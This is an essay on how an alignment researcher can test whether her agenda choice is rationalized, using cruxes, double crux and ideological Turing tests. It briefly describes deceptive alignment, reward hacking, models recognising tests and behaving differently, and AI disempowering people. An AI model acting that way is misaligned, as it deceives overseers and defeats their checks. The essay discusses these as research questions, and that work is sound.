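The skill-swap test can reveal when a researcher applies one standard to themselves and another to everyone else. Its main weakness is that someone who overrates an agenda for everybody passes easily. After four years surrounded by interpretability researchers, Nadia may sincerely believe that almost every capable person should join them. She would then give Tom the advice she follows herself, for the same reasons, and pass the test even if she was wrong.

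A "no" doesn't show that the case is self-serving, because researchers who had sensibly divided the work by comparative advantage would give the same answer. But researchers who had only convinced themselves that they were especially talented would say no too.

Taken alone, then, either answer has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The test is more informative when the researcher has already committed to one of the claims. If they have argued in public that the field needs their agenda most, a "no" is stronger evidence against their case than a "yes" is for it. As an invented example, suppose 10 per cent of such researchers with a sound case would fail to recommend the agenda to a capable colleague with other skills, compared with 40 per cent of those who are rationalizing. If the odds that the case is sound start out even, a "no" lowers the probability to 20 per cent, while a "yes" raises it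 only to 60 per cent.

### What would you advise a newcomer with your abilities?

In a variant of the test, a researcher imagines someone with the same skills who has not published any papers, joined a team or told anyone that interpretability is the future, and asks what that person should work on. This checks for habit and for the sunk cost fallacy, which is continuing with something because of the effort already put into it, even though continuing can't recover that effort.

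A researcher who has been in a field for years may still benefit from collaborators, software, and a reputation that helps them recruit, and would have to rebuild some of these after a move. If their advice to a newcomer differs from their own choice, they should list the assets that explain the difference and estimate how much time and money it would take to replace them.

Suppose a researcher thinks that someone with their abilities would produce 1.3 times as much value per month on evaluations as on interpretability, but that they would lose nine months of output by moving. Over the next T months, they would produce T units of value by staying and 1.3 × (T − 9) by moving, so moving is better only if T is more than 39. A newcomer would have to spend time learning either agenda, so they should choose evaluations. A researcher who expects AI systems to take over most alignment research within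 three years can reasonably recommend evaluations to newcomers while staying in interpretability. The lost output doesn't justify staying if the researcher expects to do this work for another ten years.

The variant has its own weakness, because the newcomer inherits the researcher's opinions. If Nadia overrates either interpretability or her talent for it, she will give the newcomer the same bad advice she gave herself. She also gained many of her abilities during four years of interpretability work, and a real newcomer wouldn't have those. It's therefore worth running the variant again with only the general abilities she had when she started, such as mathematics and programming. If the answer changes, it may be right for her to continue even if she was wrong to start.

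### Related tests

Julia Galef's *The Scout Mindset* (2021) describes an outsider test, in which people imagine that someone else has suddenly taken over their position. Galef's example is Intel in 1985, when the company was losing money on memory chips. Its president, Andy Grove, asked the chief executive, Gordon Moore, what a new chief executive would do if the board threw them both out. Moore answered that the new chief executive would get out of memory chips, and he and Grove then did so. Unlike a newcomer, the outsider has the researcher's team, software and reputation, but not the researcher's attachment to them. The outsider is probably the better comparison for an established researcher, because it doesn't require them to ignore assets they have.

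In Galef's double-standard test, people check whether they would judge another person or group the way they judge their own. An interpretability researcher might excuse five years without a widely used safety method because the field is young. They can ask whether they would accept that excuse for a rival agenda of the same age. Unlike the skill-swap test, this can help expose an inflated belief about the agenda's importance, because it examines the evidence behind that belief.

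The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test in 2006 to detect status quo bias, a preference for the way things are simply because they are that way. If someone thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity, they should ask whether it would also be bad to reduce it. If so, they need to explain why the present level is best. A researcher who spends four days a week on interpretability and one on evaluations can ask whether three or five days of interpretability would be better. They may have a good reason for four, such as having tried the others. But an enthusiast who thinks everyone should do more interpretability, themselves included, will pass the test because they have no status quo bias to detect.

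| Test | What the researcher imagines | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Skill swap | An equally capable person with other skills | An argument for importance that really rests on fit |
| Newcomer | Their own abilities without their history | Sunk cost and habit |
| Outsider | A stranger taking over their position | Attachment to past choices |
| Double standard | A rival agenda with the same record | Easier standards for their own agenda |
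| Reversal | A change in the opposite direction | Preference for the present arrangement |

### Do people think more clearly about other people's choices?

Most of these tests assume that people reason better when they step back from their own perspective. Psychologists have tested this assumption in experiments about romantic betrayals, quarrels and students' careers. None of the experiments described here included the skill-swap test, so they can support the idea behind it but can't show that the test works.

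*Exploring Solomon's Paradox* (Grossmann and Kross, 2014) named the effect after the biblical king who gave others excellent advice but managed his own life badly. Grossmann and Kross asked 104 students in relationships to imagine that either their own partner or their best friend's partner had been unfaithful. The students answered questions about whether they needed more information, whether they would look for a compromise, how far they had considered other people's perspectives, and how many ways the future might turn out. Those thinking about a friend scored about one standard deviation higher on the combined measure, which Grossmann and Kross call wise reasoning.

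In their second experiment, with 120 students, Grossmann and Kross also told some students to think about the betrayal using "I" and "me", and others to use names and the third person, even when the problem was their own. Students who thought about their own problem in the first person averaged −0.58. Those who used their own name averaged 0.15, close to the 0.20 and 0.35 of the two groups thinking about a friend. Frank and MacDonald (2018) reanalysed the data and reproduced the main comparison, but needed Grossmann and Kross's code to match some of the other statistics. They checked the calculations but did not repeat the experiment with new people.

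In the third experiment, 469 adults considered a betrayal by a friend or relative. Using the third person again narrowed the gap but did not quite close it. Adults aged 60 to 80 showed the same gap as those aged 20 to 40, which should worry senior researchers who expect experience to protect them.

Later studies found a smaller effect. Xu, Zhang and Wang (2022), in *The Psychological Mechanisms Underlying Solomon's Paradox*, asked 399 people to recall a real conflict, either their own or a friend's, and rate how useful wise-reasoning strategies would be for resolving it. The average rating was 3.73 out of 5 for friends' conflicts and 3.50 for people's own. Lin, Zheng and Wang (2023), in *Do bystanders always see more than the players?*, combined 20 samples from six studies and found an average difference of 0.32 standard deviations. With a difference that size, there is about a 59 per cent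 chance that a randomly chosen person thinking about someone else's conflict would outscore one thinking about their own. The effect was 0.48 in samples of under 100 people and 0.22 in larger ones. That pattern can arise when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, but Lin and colleagues did not test for this because they had too few studies.

The gap may also depend on culture. In *Awe and Wise Reasoning* (2026), Cheng, Jia and colleagues found a small gap among Americans in two studies (3.74 against 3.58 in the first). They found essentially none among Chinese participants, except in a third study, where some had just recalled an experience of awe. The difference between the two countries was not statistically significant in the first study, so this is only weak evidence that the gap varies. Perhaps a close friend's quarrel feels less distant to Chinese participants. If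 so, a researcher who imagines advising their closest collaborator may get less distance than one who imagines advising someone in another group.

The people who scored higher in these experiments weren't necessarily right more often. Answers scored higher if they showed humility and readiness to compromise, but a person whose partner has cheated may have good reasons not to want to compromise. Grossmann and Kross also asked people how certain they were of their answers, which is probably the question most relevant to an overconfident researcher. In the third experiment, the replies to that question were not consistent with the rest of the wise-reasoning measure, and Grossmann and Kross dropped them from the analysis. Considering more perspectives would be useful to someone choosing an agenda, but these studies can't show that it leads to a better choice.

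It seems people can be trained to think about themselves in the third person. A team led by Grossmann (2021) trained people to reflect on everyday conflicts this way, and their reasoning became wiser than that of people who reflected in the first person or received no instructions about pronouns. Nadia could therefore add a quick step to the test by writing "Nadia works on interpretability because..." and seeing whether the rest of the sentence still sounds convincing.

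### Advice has its own biases

Experiments on choosing jobs and courses of study, which are closer to choosing an agenda than infidelity is, suggest that advisers make mistakes of their own. A researcher who notices a gap between their advice and their own choice therefore can't assume that the advice is better.

Kray and Gonzalez (1999), in *Differential weighting in choice versus advice*, gave 138 people a hypothetical choice between two jobs, each better on one attribute. People advising an acquaintance picked the job that was better on the more important attribute more often than people choosing for themselves. Another study, of 62 people and with three attributes, found the same pattern. Kray and Gonzalez conclude that advisers focus on the most prominent attribute, while choosers weigh all of them more evenly. In alignment, the prominent attribute is an agenda's importance. Nadia may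 therefore tell Tom to take up interpretability because she has thought too little about how slow he would be at it, and her careless "yes" would look like a principled commitment to the agenda.

Their third study used a real event, a coming budget cut that would force some university students to change their major. Among 170 students, those advising someone in another department were more likely to recommend staying in the current major than those deciding for themselves were to choose it. This is a problem for the newcomer and outsider tests, which rely on distance to reduce the influence of past choices. The advisers may have been thinking about loyalty to a subject and forgetting about the budget.

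Danziger, Montal and Barkan (2012), in *Idealistic Advice and Pragmatic Choice*, found a similar gap between ideals and practicalities. Students considered a biology graduate who had always wanted to study medicine and had just received both a place at medical school and a lucrative job offer. About 69 per cent of those acting as advisers recommended medical school, but only 43 per cent of those imagining the choice as their own picked it. When advisers first answered questions about how to stay healthy, which put them in a practical frame of mind, only 45 per cent recommended it. The choosers may have been timid, or they may have thought harder about seven years of medical school. The experiment doesn't show which, so a researcher whose advice is bolder than their choice shouldn't assume that the choice is the biased one.

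Some evidence also favours advisers. Danziger and colleagues cite Jonas and Frey (2003), who found that after making an initial decision, people choosing for themselves were more likely than advisers to look for information that confirmed it. A researcher with an established agenda has more reason to worry about this bias than about any other.

Danziger and colleagues also found that the order of the questions matters. In an experiment with 81 students, 75 per cent of advisers recommended medical school if they had first imagined giving advice, compared with 54 per cent if they had first imagined making the choice themselves. A researcher who begins the skill-swap test by reviewing their own decision will probably give advice closer to that decision, so the advice should come first. They can then consider practical details, such as who would supervise Tom and what he would have to learn,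 and see whether they would still give the same advice.

Asking a real colleague for advice avoids some of these problems, but only if the researcher hides their own preference. In another of the experiments, students advised someone choosing between a punctual project partner and a considerate one. When the students heard that this person preferred the considerate partner, 70 per cent recommended that partner, compared with 50 per cent when they heard that the person preferred the punctual one. Advisers who agreed with the stated preference were also much less likely to suggest looking carefully at the alternative.

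## Stating in advance what would change your mind

A researcher who overrates an agenda no matter who works on it can pass the skill-swap test, so they also need to examine the beliefs that make the agenda look valuable. They can write down their cruxes, which are the beliefs that would make them choose a different agenda if they turned out to be false. Giving up one of the other supporting beliefs would make the researcher less confident but wouldn't change what they do.

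Nadia might say that interpretability attracts good mathematicians and that its tools will work on models as large as the ones companies deploy. If she learned that the mathematicians were leaving, she would be disappointed but carry on, whereas she would probably have to find something else to work on if she learned that the tools would never work on large models.

### Making the list

Nadia lists every belief that makes interpretability look more valuable than evaluations, her best alternative. For each belief, she imagines learning that it alone is false and asks herself what she would work on. She keeps the beliefs that, if false, would lead her to work on something else. Next to each one, she writes the probability that it is false, a sign of this that other people could also observe, and the date by which she expects to see it. She dates the list and gives someone a copy.

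One entry might read: "There is a 30 per cent chance that our tools won't work on models of the size companies deploy. I will accept that they don't work if they miss more than half of the flaws that another group plants in such a model by December 2027."

Some people get stuck because their position feels too basic to break down. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an organisation that teaches reasoning at workshops, advises them to describe what they expect to happen if they are right, instead of asking why they hold the belief. It also recommends narrow questions. "How much of our next $10,000 should go to interpretability?" is easier to answer than "Is interpretability more important than evaluations?"

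### How much does a crux matter?

Some cruxes deserve much more attention than others. A simple formula gives the value of finding out about one:

value of a crux = chance that it resolves against you × value gained by switching if it does

This is a special case of what decision analysts call the expected value of perfect information. *Value of Imperfect Information* (Doss-Gollin, 2026) uses the example of an umbrella that costs $5 to carry, on a day with a 30 per cent chance of rain. Getting caught in the rain without it costs $50, so carrying it is better. A perfect forecast would let you leave the umbrella at home 70 per cent of the time and save $5 each time, so the forecast is worth 0.7 × $5 = $3.50.

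Suppose Nadia expects to produce 10 units of value over the next three years if she works on interpretability, or 7 if she moves to evaluations, after subtracting what she would lose by switching. She has three beliefs on her list, and assumes for now that she will soon learn whether each is true.

| Belief | Chance it is false | Interpretability if false | Evaluations if false | Gain from switching | Value of the crux |
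|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will probably cause a catastrophe unless alignment improves | 40% | 4 | 2.8 | None | 0 |
| Models will recognise most tests of their behaviour | 20% | 6 | 9 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Interpretability tools will work on models of the size companies deploy | 30% | 3 | 7 | 4 | 1.2 |

Nadia is least sure of her belief about catastrophe, and she and her colleagues argue about it more than anything else. But if it is false, both agendas lose 60 per cent of their value and interpretability is still worth more. The belief may be a crux for whether to work on alignment at all, but it can't help her choose between these two agendas. She should worry most about whether the tools will work on large models, which she and her colleagues probably discuss less often. Learning the answer now would be worth 1.2 units, or about four months of her interpretability work. A real experiment would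 be worth less, because its result would take time to arrive and could mislead her.

### Double crux

*Double crux* (Sabien, 2017) describes a version of this exercise that CFAR developed for two people who disagree. They look for a second statement that they also disagree about, and that would change either person's mind about the original question. In Sabien's example, one person might support school uniforms because they think uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge one another by their clothes, while the other opposes uniforms because they think this is false. If each would switch sides on learning that they were wrong about this, they have found a double crux.

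Suppose Nadia wants her group's next hire to do interpretability, and her colleague Tom wants someone who can build evaluations. They first define their terms and pick a specific case, such as this vacancy. Each then lists their own cruxes before hearing the other's, so that neither just reacts to the other, and they compare lists. If both wrote that the choice depends on whether interpretability tools will work on large models, they imagine first that the tools will work and then that they won't, to check that the answer would change their minds. If it wouldn't, they look for another crux. Sabien counts finding a double crux as progress even before anyone has settled it, because the two now agree on what evidence would decide the question.

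The evidence that double crux works is thin. Dan, a member of CFAR's staff, published figures from workshops where pairs of participants had about 20 minutes to try it. Of 124 people, 49 per cent said they had found a double crux. All participants rated the value of their conversation, and the average was 7.82 out of 10, with 8.08 among those who had found a double crux and 7.56 among the rest. The difference was larger between people who had found it easy to think of an interesting disagreement (8.14) and people who had not (7.08), so having a good topic may have mattered more than finding a double crux.

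There was no comparison group that simply talked for 20 minutes, and the handout didn't ask whether anyone had changed their mind. In the CFAR handbook version of the essay, Sabien says the method has had some preliminary success but no formal study. According to *Musings on Double Crux (and "Productive Disagreement")*, the method had hardly spread beyond the circles around CFAR.

In *Contra double crux*, Lewis (2017) argues that double cruxes are rare on topics where reasonable people differ. One person's crux may not matter to the other, or they may agree which way a consideration points but disagree about how strongly. Lewis thinks that the method's benefit comes from habits it requires, such as treating a disagreement as a joint problem, and that people who already have those habits gain nothing more from it.

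Lewis's objection also applies to a researcher working alone. Suppose five separate reasons each contribute 1.2 units to Nadia's estimate of 10 for interpretability, and evaluations would still be worth 7. If one reason is wrong, interpretability falls to 8.8, and if two are wrong, to 7.6, so she would find no cruxes by imagining her beliefs false one at a time. But if three are wrong, it falls to 6.4, and she should switch. If each reason has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, there is about a 16 per cent chance that at least three are. Failing to find a single crux therefore doesn't prove that she is rationalizing, but she should also try imagining several of her beliefs false at once.

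### Christiano and Alfour look for a crux

On 11 December 2022, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center and Gabriel Alfour of the AI safety company Conjecture discussed in writing, for about two hours, how difficult alignment is. The format was looser than double crux, but Conjecture had set up the discussion partly to identify cruxes and provided a moderator.

Alfour was pessimistic because AI developers were racing one another, people are bad at the kind of abstract problem that alignment poses, and there was little time to improve. He expected 1 to 5 per cent of total investment to go to alignment, while Christiano expected 5 to 50 per cent, depending on how severe the risks looked. Adding up the spending might not have settled their disagreement, because Christiano guessed that Alfour wouldn't count much of it as real alignment work, and Alfour agreed.

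They also disagreed about how much can be learned in the laboratory. Christiano was confident that researchers could study reward hacking there, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, before it became dangerous. He was less sure about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later, but he thought that if it arose, researchers would have a better than even chance of studying it in the same way. Alfour doubted that laboratory results would carry over to systems acting in the real world.

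Much of the discussion after that was about a proposal to have one AI supervise another that makes plans. Alfour worried that the planner would acquire abilities the supervisor couldn't keep up with. Christiano kept asking how that could happen if both learned from the same data.

Alfour and Christiano reached a disagreement that Alfour said felt like a crux. Alfour feared that even a well-aligned model would become part of a larger system of models, tools and stored information that nobody had aligned. Christiano thought that by the time this problem became severe, AI systems would be better than people at reasoning about it. Alfour replied that it could happen very quickly, and Christiano answered that faster AI would speed up the solution as well as the problem.

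Christiano broadly agreed that interpretability and several other standard methods wouldn't help with this risk. He also accepted that, in principle, a model using something as simple as pencil and paper could end up disempowering everyone without representing that fact internally. He may have believed both things already. Neither man said his overall view had changed, and nobody recorded their probabilities before and after, so a small shift would have gone unnoticed.

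They also did not establish that this was a double crux, because neither said what he would conclude if he turned out to be wrong about larger systems. Christiano guessed that it explained some but not all of their other disagreements. They decided they had too little time to explore it and spent the last 20 minutes discussing how AI companies would behave.

Nadia should still add a belief from the discussion to her list. If dangerous reasoning happens across many models and their tools, studying the inside of one model may not reveal it. She could check whether methods that predict how a model behaves alone still work when it shares notes with other models.

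In its retrospective on the series, Conjecture reported mixed feelings and paused the project. Participants and moderators enjoyed and valued the discussions, but organising them took a lot of time. Many of the people Conjecture approached wanted to take part but said that their employers wouldn't let them share their views publicly, even though they could edit the transcript or veto publication. OpenAI strongly advised one employee not to publish a discussion they had already had. Rohin Shah of DeepMind commented that DeepMind had not discouraged him from speaking and that Conjecture still had to clean up the transcript of his discussion. Conjecture expected the published discussions to improve people's understanding of cruxes, but reported no case of anyone changing their mind. For a researcher who wants to test their own beliefs, a private conversation with a critic is probably easier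 to arrange and just as useful.

### Choosing cruxes that are safe

Writing a list of cruxes is an easy check to pass, because a rationalizing researcher can fill it with beliefs that will never give her a reason to switch agendas. Suppose Nadia names the belief that interpretability will work on AI systems far more capable than people. She thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it is false, and she would gain 6 units by switching if it were. If there is only a one in ten chance of finding out within three years, the chance that it resolves against her in time is 5 per cent, so the crux is worth 0.3 units, compared with 3 if she were sure to find out. A belief that she is almost certain is true is also worth little as a crux, since a 2 per cent chance of gaining 6 units is worth 0.12.

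When a crux can't be resolved soon, CFAR advises looking for further cruxes beneath it until one is something a person can research or test. For example, Nadia might ask whether tools that work on a small model still work on one ten times larger. This search can be worthwhile, since the Forecasting Research Institute found that questions about AI risk developed through expert interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular ones from forecasting platforms.

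She can also protect her choice by underestimating the value of evaluations, which makes the gain from switching look small whatever happens to interpretability. It would help to have an evaluations researcher estimate that column of the table, although that person also has a stake, in the opposite direction.

### Explaining away the result

If the tools have missed most of the planted flaws by December 2027, Nadia can still say that the flaws were unrealistic. This is harder if she wrote down beforehand what would count as a realistic flaw. Conjecture argues that public statements act as small commitments, and that people who discuss their views only in private tend to take inconsistent positions over time. This is plausible, but Conjecture gives no data to support it.

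The closest evidence comes from scientists who commit to their hypotheses and methods before they see any results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared ordinary psychology papers with registered reports, which journals review and provisionally accept before the researchers collect their data. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers but only 44 per cent of the registered reports. Some of that gap must come from journals' preference for positive results, and researchers may choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses, so the comparison can't show how much difference writing down the prediction made. A researcher's private list of what would change their mind is also much weaker than a registered report, because no editor holds them to it.

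A researcher who stays with an agenda after a crux proves false isn't necessarily rationalizing. Sabien says that someone whose stated reasons turn out to be false may change their mind, or may discover that they had other reasons they never stated. Suppose 25 per cent of researchers with a sound case would stay because their list of reasons was incomplete, compared with 75 per cent of those who are rationalizing. If the case had a 50 per cent chance of being sound beforehand, staying would lower that to 25 per cent. If Nadia stays, she should at least add the newly discovered reason to her list, with its own sign and date.

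### Do people know their real reasons?

Nadia might write an honest list and still be wrong about why she chose interpretability. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued in an influential paper that people are largely unaware of what drives their choices and make up explanations afterwards. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found that people are often more aware than that. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes or films that varied on nine attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices.

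The correlation between a person's reported and actual weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of films. Decision scientists had predicted only 0.44 for homes. Observers who saw all of a person's choices, and earned a bonus for accuracy, estimated the weights less accurately than that person did. So people weren't just inferring their reasons from their own behaviour.

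But accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits Morris and colleagues measured, including how much insight people thought they had, reliably predicted who would be accurate.

Farber (2026) found much less self-knowledge in a study of food choices. Only 12.9 per cent of 471 people correctly named the factor that mattered most in their choices, compared with about 11 per cent expected from random guessing among the nine factors. Farber estimated nine weights from only 27 choices per person, so some of the mismatches may be errors in the estimates.

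Choosing an agenda is harder to introspect about than either task. Morris and colleagues told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and asked them about it soon afterwards. Nadia chose interpretability four years ago, and wanting to work with particular people is a more awkward reason to admit than wanting a bigger kitchen. She also has to predict what would change her mind, which Morris and colleagues didn't ask anyone to do.

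An experiment on language models suggests a way to find cruxes that doesn't depend on introspection. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had models forecast the same event several times, and looked for factual questions that the forecasts disagreed on and that could have changed the conclusion. They also asked the models to predict those questions in advance, then grouped questions that meant the same thing. For 59 basketball games, only 13.4 per cent of the groups contained both a predicted question and one that the forecasts had disagreed on, compared with 39.2 per cent when the labels were shuffled at random.

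These were mostly small models, and people may be better at predicting what would change their minds. But Nadia can still use the procedure by writing out her case for interpretability from scratch several times, weeks apart, without looking at the earlier versions. If her reasons keep changing but her conclusion stays the same, those reasons are probably not why she still works on interpretability.

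## Ideological Turing tests on rival agendas

Nadia may miss cruxes if she doesn't know the case for the alternatives. For example, if she has never heard the best argument for evaluations, she won't notice that her choice depends on having an answer to it. An ideological Turing test (ITT) checks whether she knows the other side's case. She passes if she can state it so well that its supporters can't tell her from one of their own.

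The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the test on the website Econlib (2011). Paul Krugman had said in an interview that liberals can explain what conservatives think, but conservatives can't do the same for liberals. To check this, Caplan suggested that he join five randomly chosen liberals with PhDs in social science in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman would.

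Caplan considered the ability to pass the test "a genuine symptom of objectivity and wisdom". He also thought the results could be evidence about the positions themselves. A position is more likely to be right if nearly everyone who learns to explain it ends up agreeing, and less likely if people who can explain it correctly still reject it.

### Running the test on an alignment agenda

There seems to be no published ITT between alignment agendas. Many alignment researchers write on LessWrong, but the posts under its *Ideological Turing Tests* tag, which include a test on vegetarianism and a report from a meetup, don't include one. Caplan's design would be fairly easy to adapt, though.

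Nadia needs an organiser, five evaluations researchers to write alongside her, and perhaps twelve more to act as judges. The judges shouldn't know how she writes. All six writers answer the same questions, writing as evaluations researchers and at about the same length, and then take follow-up questions in an anonymous chat. The organiser should give the five evaluations researchers a reason to make an effort, such as a prize for the most convincing answers, or Nadia may stand out as the only one who tried.

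Some questions should be objections Nadia would make. For example, the judges could ask how evaluations can be useful if models recognise them, or what result would persuade the writer to give up the agenda. A researcher who has been fooling herself probably knows what her rivals conclude, but may not know how they answer her objections.

The judges should avoid questions that only test whether someone belongs to the group. In a follow-up post on Econlib (2011), Caplan guessed that the easiest way to catch him would be to ask about current events and personalities, because he didn't follow the news, or to ask for a political mood that he couldn't imitate. An evaluations researcher could catch Nadia by asking who had just left which team, but she could understand the agenda perfectly without knowing that.

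Each judge then votes for the writer they think is the impostor. If they can't tell Nadia from the other five writers, each has a one in six chance of picking her, so she should expect about two of the twelve votes. Assuming the judges vote independently, she would get five or more by bad luck only about 4 per cent of the time, so five votes is a reasonable threshold for failing. But a pass from twelve judges is weak evidence, because if each had a 40 per cent chance of spotting her, she would still pass 44 per cent of the time.

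### Why understanding rivals bears on bias

Taber and Lodge's well-informed students read mostly their own side. If Nadia has done the same for four years, she has probably missed some of the case for evaluations, and an ideological Turing test could show her what she missed. Failing it would mean that she has been comparing interpretability with a weaker version of the evaluations agenda than the real one.

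Passing is less informative than failing, because someone can know all the arguments for a rival agenda and still weigh them unfairly, as those students did. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80 per cent of researchers with a sound case would pass, compared with 60 per cent of those who are rationalizing. If the two are equally likely at the start, a pass raises the probability that the case is sound from 50 per cent to only 57, while a fail lowers it to 33.

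Neither result measures how well Nadia is suited to an agenda. She could explain perfectly why evaluations matter and still be half as productive at building them as she is at interpretability.

### Can people pass for their opponents?

Most people can give their opponents' reasons surprisingly well, at least in writing. In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) recruited 600 people in Britain, 100 from each side of the arguments over Brexit, Covid-19 vaccines and veganism. Each wrote three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people then rated how strongly they agreed with the reasons, on a scale from 1 to 7, without knowing who had written them. Each reason received ratings from ten people on each side.

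Brand and colleagues used two standards for a pass. A reason met the relative standard if the people its writer was imitating agreed with it at least as much as they agreed, on average, with reasons from their own side. It met the absolute standard if they chose "agree" or "strongly agree".

| Writers | Pass rate, relative standard | Pass rate, absolute standard |
|---|---|---|
| Vegans | 71% | 32% |
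| Non-vegans | 71% | 71% |
| Opponents of Covid-19 vaccines | 54% | 54% |
| Supporters of Covid-19 vaccines | 54% | 49% |
| Leave voters | 64% | 46% |
| Remain voters | 66% | 44% |

Non-vegans were lukewarm even about reasons that other non-vegans had written, rating them 4.49 on average. They rated the vegans' imitations almost the same, at 4.46, although by the absolute standard that score suggests vegans understand people who eat meat very poorly. An ITT between alignment agendas therefore needs genuine answers for comparison, because evaluations researchers may be lukewarm about one another's arguments too.

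People who said they often read about the topic, or often discussed it with people who disagreed, were no more likely to pass. Nor were people with minority views, although one might expect vegans to have heard the case for eating meat many times. If the same is true in alignment, researchers on a small agenda such as agent foundations shouldn't assume that being surrounded by large agendas means they understand them.

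These pass rates probably overstate how well the writers could pass as the other side. The raters scored how much they agreed with the reasons and didn't try to spot impostors, and Brand and colleagues had removed sarcasm and insults before anyone rated them. Nadia's judges should see her description of evaluations unedited, so they can notice any sneering.

People who passed also judged their opponents less harshly, but the difference was mostly small. On Brexit, an estimated 41 per cent of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38 per cent of those who failed. On veganism, 70 per cent of those who passed by the absolute standard rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44 per cent of those who failed. By the relative standard, the figures were 58 and 56 per cent. The large gap may therefore mostly be due to non-vegans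 passing the absolute standard much more often than vegans did. It's also unclear whether understanding opponents makes people more generous or whether generous people try harder to understand their opponents.

*Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, published in Experimental History, describes an experiment in which Adam Mastroianni, Jason Dana and Kris Nichols tested whether people could spot political impostors. In 2019, they asked 902 American Democrats and Republicans to write at least 100 words explaining why they belonged to a party. They randomly assigned half the writers to tell the truth and half to pose as members of the other party, and offered a bonus to anyone who convinced most readers. Another 746 people each read 16 statements and earned more for correctly sorting the real from the fake.

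Readers could tell genuine statements from fakes no better than chance. They did no better with statements from their own party than with the other side's, and their confidence in a guess was unrelated to whether it was right. Strong partisans were as convincing as moderates. The writers predicted their average success accurately, but individuals' predictions were uncorrelated with their own results. A statistical model classified about 70 per cent of the statements correctly, so the fakes did contain clues that readers missed.

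### Evidence that people exaggerate

Other studies have found people worse at describing their opponents' views. In *The straw man effect* (2022), Mike Yeomans asked supporters and opponents of Barack Obama's health care law to describe the most common arguments on both sides, and paid them for doing it well. Mastroianni and colleagues say the participants were not good at it, and suggest that the difference may come from the choice of issue or from asking for a list of arguments instead of a whole statement. The format can't be the full explanation, since Brand and colleagues also asked for lists and got good imitations.

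An older experiment suggests looking for descriptions that exaggerate how extreme the other side is. In 1972, Dawes, Singer and Lemons asked students who supported the Vietnam War ("hawks") and students who opposed it ("doves") to write statements that a typical hawk and a typical dove on campus would endorse. Other hawks and doves then said whether they agreed with the statements about their own side. Caplan quotes the results on Econlib (2013) from a book chapter by the psychologist Clark McCauley. Hawks rejected as too extreme 16 of the 40 statements that doves wrote about hawks, and 11 of the 40 that fellow hawks wrote. Doves rejected 9 of the 40 that hawks wrote about doves, and 8 of the 40 that fellow doves wrote. So doves exaggerated how extreme hawks were, while hawks hardly exaggerated the doves' views.

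Nadia might make the doves' mistake by writing that a model is safe if it passes its evaluations. Most evaluations researchers would say only that a model that fails is dangerous, or that testing is better than guessing. Nadia may remember the exaggerated version because it is much easier to refute.

The hawks' rejection of 11 statements by other hawks also shows how much people on the same side can differ. Evaluations researchers disagree about what their tests are for, and judges from a single team might mistake a genuine writer from another team for the impostor, so it would be better to choose judges and writers from several teams.

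### Making the test hard enough

A hundred-word statement is too easy a test for alignment researchers. If ordinary voters can pass for members of the other party, a researcher who reads papers professionally should be able to write a convincing paragraph about evaluations, or have an AI model write one.

The economist Noah Smith argues on the blog Noahpinion (2014) that someone could pass even a longer test by memorisation. Smith has no idea what followers of the Austrian school of economics mean by their axiom that humans act, but found a defence of it on one of their websites and could have reworded it to sound spontaneous. Smith thinks an ideology has a limited number of questions and answers, so someone can learn them all without understanding them.

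One commenter replied that the same complaint applies to almost every exam. Another said that mathematics professors deal with it by changing a familiar question just enough that students need some insight to answer it. Judges can do the same in alignment. They might invent a result, such as a model whose score on a test for sabotage doubles when the instructions no longer mention a test, and ask the writers which experiment they would run next. Nadia couldn't have memorised the answer, so a good one would show that she can reason from the agenda's assumptions.

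However, nobody has shown that questioning catches more impostors. Mastroianni and colleagues think longer texts or live conversation might help, but point out that people may not know what to ask, and that everyone may start to look suspicious under questioning. These are good reasons to use professional evaluators as judges and to question the genuine writers just as hard.

The judges should also explain their votes. A commenter on Smith's post who had followed a yearly ITT between Catholics and atheists noticed that, once everyone knew the facts, the only remaining clues were emotion, emphasis and style. Nadia has little to worry about if the judges point to an odd phrase, but if they say she didn't know why the field had abandoned a certain test, she should read more before comparing the agendas again.

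Nadia would learn almost nothing from grading her own test. Mastroianni's writers couldn't tell how convincing each of them would be, even with a bonus at stake. Nadia might likewise write a page in favour of evaluations, find it fair and moving, and conclude that she isn't biased, though other readers might not be convinced.

### Does arguing the other side change people's views?

Preparing for the test might help Nadia even if the score means little. In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) studied 203 people, mostly students, who either wrote a statement or debated another participant in an anonymous chat. The researchers randomly assigned participants to argue for their own view or the opposite one on a divisive issue such as abortion law. Participants earned a bonus if judges thought their argument was the better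 one and believed they were sincere.

People who wrote in favour of the opposite view moved 0.91 standard deviations towards it or towards the middle, and were still 0.73 from their starting position at a follow-up two to six weeks later. They also felt warmer towards people who disagreed with them, but this had faded by the follow-up. People who debated from the opposite side still felt warmer at the follow-up, by 0.37 standard deviations.

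Gamba and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to debate or write, so their results are weak evidence that debate has more lasting effects on feelings than writing. They ran the debates first, with 151 people, and the writing sessions afterwards, with 52. At the follow-up, they couldn't rule out that people who had debated for their own side had warmed just as much. The change of position among the writers is the firmer result, because those who wrote in favour of their own view barely moved.

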